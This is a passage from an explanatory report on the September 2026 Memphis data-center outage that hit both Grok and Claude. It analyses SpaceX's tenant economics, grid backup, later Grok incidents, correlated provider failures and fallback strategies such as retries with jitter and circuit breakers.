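Losing a tenant would cost SpaceX far more than giving a credit. By the end of March 2027, Anthropic and Google will both be free to give notice on all their agreements, which together should bring SpaceX about $4 billion a month, or $12 billion over three months. Even a small rise in the chance that either leaves could therefore cost SpaceX more, on average, than refunding a morning's rent. Tenants can also use an outage to bargain for a lower price or firmer uptime guarantees when they renew.

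SpaceX played down this risk in its June letter to the SEC, arguing that it could "easily" redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because frontier computing was scarce, or use it for its own models. That was a reasonable argument in 2026, but replacing a tenant as large as Anthropic might still take time. Reliability would also matter more if chips became plentiful and customers could choose between sites.

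The shortage makes downtime less likely to drive tenants away, but it makes spare capacity more expensive. According to Udinmwen, Musk warned SpaceX's engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense because Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same chips. At Google's price, holding 10,000 GPUs in reserve for failover would cost SpaceX about $84 million a month in lost income. That is far more than the rent refund for a 3.6-hour outage, but less than the $125 million credit in the example above.

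Udinmwen also wrote that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting computing power to the two companies. This is probably too high, because the whole AI segment, which also includes Grok, X and Cursor, brought in 52% of third-quarter revenue.

### Connecting Colossus 2 to the grid

On November 29, almost three months after the outage, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no statement from the utility that day to support the figure.

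Three days later, IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) reported that the utility had announced the connection. The article attributed the figure of almost a gigawatt only to Musk.

The utility's last known approval was much smaller. On August 20, its board approved a request by MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site, for more than 100 megawatts, according to a Memphis *Commercial Appeal* report cited by Voltgrid News. Because "more than 100" has no upper limit, the approval neither confirms nor contradicts Musk's figure.

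A spokesman for the utility said that MZX Tech would become a direct customer and that SpaceXAI would build the lines and transformers itself. The project began before the outage, and SpaceX has not presented it as a repair.

As backup, a 100-megawatt link would supply about a tenth of the power Epoch AI estimated for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, enough to keep some halls running or to shut the rest down in an orderly way. A link of almost a gigawatt would supply nearly all of it, but might not cover the cooling as well.

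But the new supply may not give the site more backup, because SpaceX may use it to run more chips. IT之家 reported that the supply would support more GPUs for training Grok, and that SpaceX planned to keep a dedicated gas plant as the main source while the grid's share gradually rose. If SpaceX adds a gigawatt of supply and then a gigawatt of chips, the site will need both sources to run at full load.

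If SpaceX reserves enough of the grid supply, Colossus 2 could keep running when turbines crack, gas deliveries stop or hot weather cuts the turbines' output. A large grid also absorbs the sudden power swings of AI training more easily than a group of turbines can. The site would still need its batteries to power the machines while it switched between sources.

The grid can't help with a fault in the equipment that both sources share. Suppose the turbine supply fails for 10 hours a year, the grid for 2 hours, and the site's own switchgear and cables for 4. With turbines alone, the machines lose power for about 14 hours a year. If either source can carry the full load and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about eight seconds a year:

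10 × 2 / 8,760 = 0.0023 hours

The total falls from 14 hours to about 4, because the 4 hours from the shared equipment remain. A grid connection does not prevent chiller failures, broken network links or bad software updates, and it adds risks such as storm damage and brief voltage dips.

It is therefore unclear whether the new link would have prevented the September outage. A large enough grid supply could have taken over if the crew damaged a line from the turbines, but the machines would still have lost power if the damage was between the main switchgear and the halls.

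### Later Grok outages

Grok's most serious later outage came on December 4. SpaceXAI's own models failed at 21:53 UTC, and IsAIDownNow's *Grok outage on 4 December 2026* (2026) records the end at 23:15, 82 minutes later. The failure affected the API and grok.com, much as in September. The tracker's copy of SpaceXAI's notice does not include a cause or location. The cause could have been another data-center failure or a faulty update to the software that serves the models.

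On November 27, a search tool that developers use through the API failed at 04:27 UTC. At 15:59, SpaceXAI reported errors in chat and agent requests "across all models". IsAIDownNow's *Grok problems on 27 November 2026* (2026) counts both faults as one incident of 13 hours and 55 minutes, but the wider fault lasted at most two hours and 23 minutes.

The longest entry, IsAIDownNow's *Grok problems on 19 November 2026* (2026), is even more misleading. It records 150 hours and 53 minutes of trouble, but Grok was not down for all of that time. The entry starts with a fault in Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that SpaceXAI offers alongside its own, and continues through several smaller problems that overlapped or followed closely. A second tracker, APIStatus.watch's *xAI Grok outage history*, splits the same period into three incidents totaling about 55 hours.

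The table lists the incidents that the two trackers recorded after the September outage. APIStatus.watch began on September 7 and shows none before October 26.

| Start in 2026 (UTC) | Duration | What failed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26–31 | Seven incidents, from 10 minutes to 9 h 35 min | Not stated | APIStatus.watch |
| November 1–12 | Ten incidents, from 15 minutes to 5 h 15 min | Not stated | APIStatus.watch |
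| November 19, 16:02 | About 2 days 5 h | Gemini 4 Carbon, and from November 20 a toolkit for building agents | IsAIDownNow for the faults, APIStatus.watch for the duration |
| November 23, 03:03 | Probably 35 min | Grok 4.5 | IsAIDownNow for the fault, APIStatus.watch for the duration |
| November 25, 13:58 | Probably 59 min | Incoming email for Grok Bot | IsAIDownNow for the fault, APIStatus.watch for the duration |
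| November 26, 10:45 | 32 min | Grok Bot | IsAIDownNow |
| November 27, 04:27 | 13 h 55 min | Document search in the API; chat and agent requests from 15:59 | IsAIDownNow |
| November 30, 15:13 | 25 h 16 min | Code updates and notifications in Origin, a service for programmers | IsAIDownNow |
| December 4, 06:22 | 14 min | Image generation in Grok Bot | IsAIDownNow |
| December 4, 21:53 | 1 h 22 min | SpaceXAI's own models, on the API and grok.com | IsAIDownNow |
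| December 5, 06:06 | 24 min | Code suggestions in Grok Build | IsAIDownNow |

SpaceXAI did not mention Memphis or state any causes in the notices that IsAIDownNow copied. It wrote that it had identified the cause of the December 4 image-generation fault but did not name it. APIStatus.watch gives no causes or locations for the October and early November incidents, so a fault in Memphis could have caused any of them.

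According to APIStatus.watch, Grok's uptime fell from 100% in September to 97.15% in October and 86.93% in November, up to the 27th. The months aren't comparable, so these figures don't show that reliability collapsed after Musk's promise. The September figure leaves out the outage of September 3, because the tracker started four days later. The November figure counts every hour of a partial fault as downtime, including about two days when the main problem was with a Google model.

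SpaceXAI's status page also covered more products by then. On September 3 it had no entries for Cursor or other companies' models. By late November it included both, as well as Grok Bot and Origin. A page that covers more products will list more incidents even if each product is as reliable as before.

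## Planning for rival AI services that fail together

On the morning of September 3, a company that used Claude for its main work and kept Grok as a backup had trouble with both for two hours and 46 minutes. It had followed the usual advice to buy from two suppliers, which assumes that they fail at different times and for different reasons. But two AI companies that run on chips in the same building may fail together for the same reason, whether or not Memphis caused Claude's outage that day.

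### Why customers can't see a shared site

A contract for an AI service usually names a product and a price, and sometimes an uptime target. It seldom names a building, because the provider wants to be able to move models between sites as demand changes. Providers organize their status pages by product too. SpaceXAI's page listed two American regions separately, but both went down when a single site in Memphis failed.

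Providers could reveal that they share a site when they explain an outage, but they rarely give detailed explanations. In *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages since January 2025, Wu (2026) found that 95% of providers' incident reports give no root cause. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) examined 537 earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, up to August 2024, and found postmortems for only 6%.

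British financial regulators worry about the same problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a dependence that a single firm can neither see nor reduce on its own. Britain already has a regime for "critical third parties", which grew out of banks' reliance on a few cloud companies. A regulator can question several suppliers and compare their answers, while an ordinary customer hears only from the ones it uses.

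Customers can still collect some evidence themselves by logging the time of every failed request to each provider. After a year, they can check how often two providers began to fail within minutes of each other. Frequent overlap may show that a backup is less independent than it looked, though it won't identify any building the providers share.

### What a shared site does to the odds

Suppose that two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, the time when both are down is:

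0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 = 13 minutes a year

Now assume that 40% of each service's downtime comes from a site they share. The 40% is only an assumption, since neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI is known to have published a real figure. Every failure at that site takes down both services together:

0.005 × 0.40 × 8,760 = 17.5 hours a year

The remaining downtime overlaps by chance for about another five minutes. The customer is therefore without both services for about 80 times as long as if they failed independently. Even if the shared site caused only 1% of each service's downtime, the total would be about 39 minutes, triple the figure for independent failures.

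The second service is still worth having, because it cuts the customer's downtime from 44 hours to under 18. But a third service that failed independently of the other two, and was also down 0.5% of the time, would cut it to about five minutes.

Services can also fail together without sharing anything. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were concentrated on weekdays and between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. In the extreme case where all downtime fell within the same 40 of the week's 168 hours, two unconnected services would be down at the same time for 55 minutes a year instead of 13.

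### How often AI services fail, and why

The 0.5% in the example is realistic for the older data. Chu and colleagues put average availability between 99.6% and 99.9% for the eight services they studied. They followed the industry custom of counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, which makes services with frequent partial outages look more reliable.

Wu's figures are much worse, partly because he counts any disruption of 60 minutes to 24 hours that affects developers, even if most requests still succeed. Between January 2025 and October 2026, he recorded 303 of these at Anthropic, totaling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totaling 887 hours. That is more than 5% of the period for each company. At those rates, both would be disrupted at the same time for about 25 hours a year by chance alone. He recorded 61 disruptions at xAI, totaling 234 hours, but a provider that reports fewer of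 its faults will also look better on this measure.

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports on complaints that American users made to Downdetector, a service run by the internet-testing company Ookla. The company counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its own median number of complaints. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. User growth probably exaggerates the trend. If Ookla took the median over the whole study, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily toward the end, even if it was just as reliable.

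It is harder to establish whether rival services tend to fail together. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different companies' outages and concluded that customers could use one as a backup for another. But in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude did, or 24%, compared with about 11% of all days. Seven is a small number, the shared weekday pattern explains part of the gap, and outages on the same day may not have overlapped. The data also end in August 2024, long before any AI company rented chips in Memphis. At that time, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's.

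Providers stated a cause for only a small and probably unrepresentative minority of disruptions. Of these, Wu attributes 27% to an upstream cloud supplier, 20% to software deployments or settings, and 19% to overload. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), whose researchers had access to Microsoft's internal records, also found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in the company's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two companies in one building are likely to share only infrastructure failures, so the risk from a common landlord depends heavily on what proportion of failures come from infrastructure.

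### The standard advice, tested against September 3

After the outage, the Cloud Security Alliance and analysts in the trade press made similar recommendations. They said customers should record which companies supply their AI providers with computing power, question those providers in writing, test their systems with two providers down, and keep a third option independent of both. The Alliance withdrew its claim that Memphis had caused Claude's outage, but the advice still holds because the lease alone was enough reason to doubt that Claude and Grok were independent.

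Customers who kept a record of their AI companies' suppliers could have seen in May that Grok was a questionable backup for Claude, because Anthropic announced its Memphis lease that month. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers' risk assessments should cover the infrastructure that AI companies run on as well as the companies themselves. A record of suppliers would not have shown which Claude models ran in Memphis, though, and it needs frequent updates. Anthropic began using the second Memphis site only a month after it announced the lease on the first.

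Customers could fill some of the gaps by sending providers written questions. They might ask whether the loss of any single site would interrupt the product, and whether the provider will give notice if that changes. This may get them further than asking where the model runs, since that answer may change within days and the provider may treat it as secret. Small customers have little power to insist on an answer, but if a provider refuses, they can still plan as if the two services shared a site.

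eWeek recommends testing a fallback by temporarily removing the primary model from a workflow. Employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. This exposes expired passwords and missing permissions on an ordinary day. But a company that removed only Claude from its workflow would have found that Grok took over perfectly well, and would have learned nothing about September 3. It had to remove both.

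As a third provider, ChatGPT could have taken over for between 73 and 132 of the 166 minutes that morning when Grok and Claude were both disrupted, depending on how long its own fault lasted. A customer who needed an answer at 15:00 UTC would have had to use a fourth provider, such as Google, which confirmed no outage of Gemini.

Some customers probably also had a simpler option, which was to stay with Claude and use a weaker model for the morning, since Anthropic's list of failures did not include its smaller models. That won't always work. In the data Chu and colleagues collected, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected its chatbot, API and developer console together, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of the services they tracked.

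### Choosing a fallback

The options differ in which failures they cover as well as in price.

| Fallback | Failures it covers | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model through another cloud | Loss of the model company's own servers or rented site | A faulty model update or a general shortage of chips can affect both routes | A second contract and some engineering |
| A third AI company | Faults confined to the first two | It may use the same landlord, or start to | New prompts, tests and legal review |
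| An open-weight model run locally | Faults at any outside AI company | Usually a less capable model, and the customer's own power can fail | Chips that sit idle most of the year |
| Queued work | Short outages, for tasks that can wait | No use in a live conversation | Delay, then a backlog |
| Manual fallback | Any AI failure | People can't match the volume of automated agents | Staff time and regular practice |

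Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and a customer who buys it there can keep the same prompts. This option would have helped on September 3 only if the cloud company ran Claude on chips elsewhere and had room for more requests. Wu's registry shows zero hours of disruption for Microsoft's and Amazon's hosted models because it counts those hours only for companies that train their own models, so the zeros are not a strong argument for this option. The registry also contains 41 incidents at the two hosts.

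A third company's model will behave differently, and someone has to measure by how much. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes ranking substitutes on the specific ability a task needs, using Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. Switching to a substitute two points lower loses much less of that ability than switching to one ten points lower. The study also warns that any fallback needs its own security, legal and risk review before use, which a bank cannot complete during an outage.

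Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. At the average prices that Anthropic and Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the 13 chips needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost between $50,000 and $109,000 a month, and a small customer would probably pay more. That is a lot to pay for chips the customer needs 44 hours a year. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip and may be good enough to sort emails or draft routine replies.

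Customers can instead pay another company to host the open-weight model, but the same model can be much less reliable at one host than at another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while at others the share approached 5%. Some hosts also returned an error message with a status code that means success. Software that checks only the code would not detect the failure or switch to the backup.

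Queuing is cheap and suits jobs such as overnight document processing, but the backlog takes time to clear. If a company normally uses 80% of the requests its contract allows, only the spare 20% is available for old work after an outage. Clearing the queue from an outage as long as Grok's 217 minutes would then take about 14 and a half hours. At 50% normal use, it would take 217 minutes.

Wu found signs of such delays among people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 49% to 92%). Over four days the shortfall was about 15%, so developers seem to have caught up on part of the work. Evidently, they didn't all switch to another AI model immediately.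 Trading programs already in use ran as normal because they didn't need a language model for each trade. A company can avoid the problem if it can use AI to write a program and then run the program without AI.

Manual work may hold up better than managers fear, at least for a few hours. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they still worked faster than they had before adopting it, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. A company that has handed a whole job to software agents has no such staff to take over.

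### How retries and mass switching overload the backup

People usually resend a failed request. When Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were having trouble, the University of Iowa told its users to try again "in a few moments". This is sensible advice for a person with one question, but software that follows it can make an outage worse.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the mechanism, using tests in which 100 AI agents sent requests to a simulated provider. When the provider failed, all 100 agents got an error at about the same moment. Each waited for the same fixed interval before retrying, so the requests arrived in one burst, exceeded the provider's limit and failed together, and the same happened on the next retry. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was brief. Retries can also cost money, because a provider may charge for the part of an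 answer it produced before the connection broke.

This gets worse when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If an app tries each request up to four times, and the gateway behind it tries each of those up to four times, one question can become 16 requests.

Pandey and Singh recommend waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random amount to each wait. One program might try again after 1.3 seconds, then 2.6, then 4.9, while another uses slightly different times, so the burst of retries spreads out. They also recommend a circuit breaker, which is software that stops sending requests to a failing provider for a while and then tests it with a few.

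Mass switching can overload a healthy provider in a similar way. Suppose two services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and half of its traffic moves to the other, the second service needs 105% of its capacity. When a shared site takes down two services, the third has to absorb traffic from both. This is probably not what happened to ChatGPT on September 3, but a customer's plan should allow for it. Customers can reserve capacity with the backup provider, or decide in advance which tasks to switch and which to leave in the queue. They should also check the backup account's request limit, which may be far too low for their normal traffic if they have hardly used the account.

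Even a switch that appears to work can lose or mix up conversations. Models don't retain earlier requests, so the switching software has to send the whole conversation to the new provider. Pandey (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, tested a system that did this and preserved the conversation in 99.2% of 750 switches, compared with almost none for simpler systems. An early version worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once, but with 100 it kept the right context only about 28% of the time and mixed in pieces of other people's conversations. Every request still returned a success code. A company that tests its failover with only a few users could therefore miss a serious privacy fault.

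### The case for renting from a rival

Anthropic's Memphis lease may well have prevented more failures than it caused. Before the lease, Anthropic was rationing access to Claude, and a service without enough chips fails when demand rises. Using more sites can also make a company less vulnerable to outages, if the remaining sites can handle the load when one goes down.

As a rough example, suppose Claude is down 44 hours a year and overload causes 19% of that time. The 19% is Wu's figure, which covers 17 companies and counts incidents, not hours. If the rented chips prevent all the overload failures, they cut downtime by about 8.3 hours a year. If the rented site then fails once a year for 3.6 hours and takes Claude down with it, the net reduction is still about 4.7 hours.

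Someone who uses only Claude benefits from the lease, which can make each service more reliable. But someone who keeps Grok as a backup may be worse off, because the two services are now down at the same time for at least 3.6 hours a year, rather than the 13 minutes expected without the lease.

The benefit may also shrink with time. Anthropic doubled some of Claude Code's usage limits when it announced the lease, so heavier use took up part of the new capacity. Once customers are using all the extra capacity, Claude depends on Memphis as much as on any other site, and losing it causes the shortage that the lease was meant to prevent.

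Anthropic could settle the matter with its own records. It would compare the share of all requests that failed for lack of chips before and after the Memphis capacity arrived, using a share because Claude's traffic was growing quickly. It would also count the requests that failed during the Memphis outage because they could not be served elsewhere. For customers with a backup, the most useful figure is the number of minutes when both services failed, broken down by site. Neither company could calculate this without the other's records.
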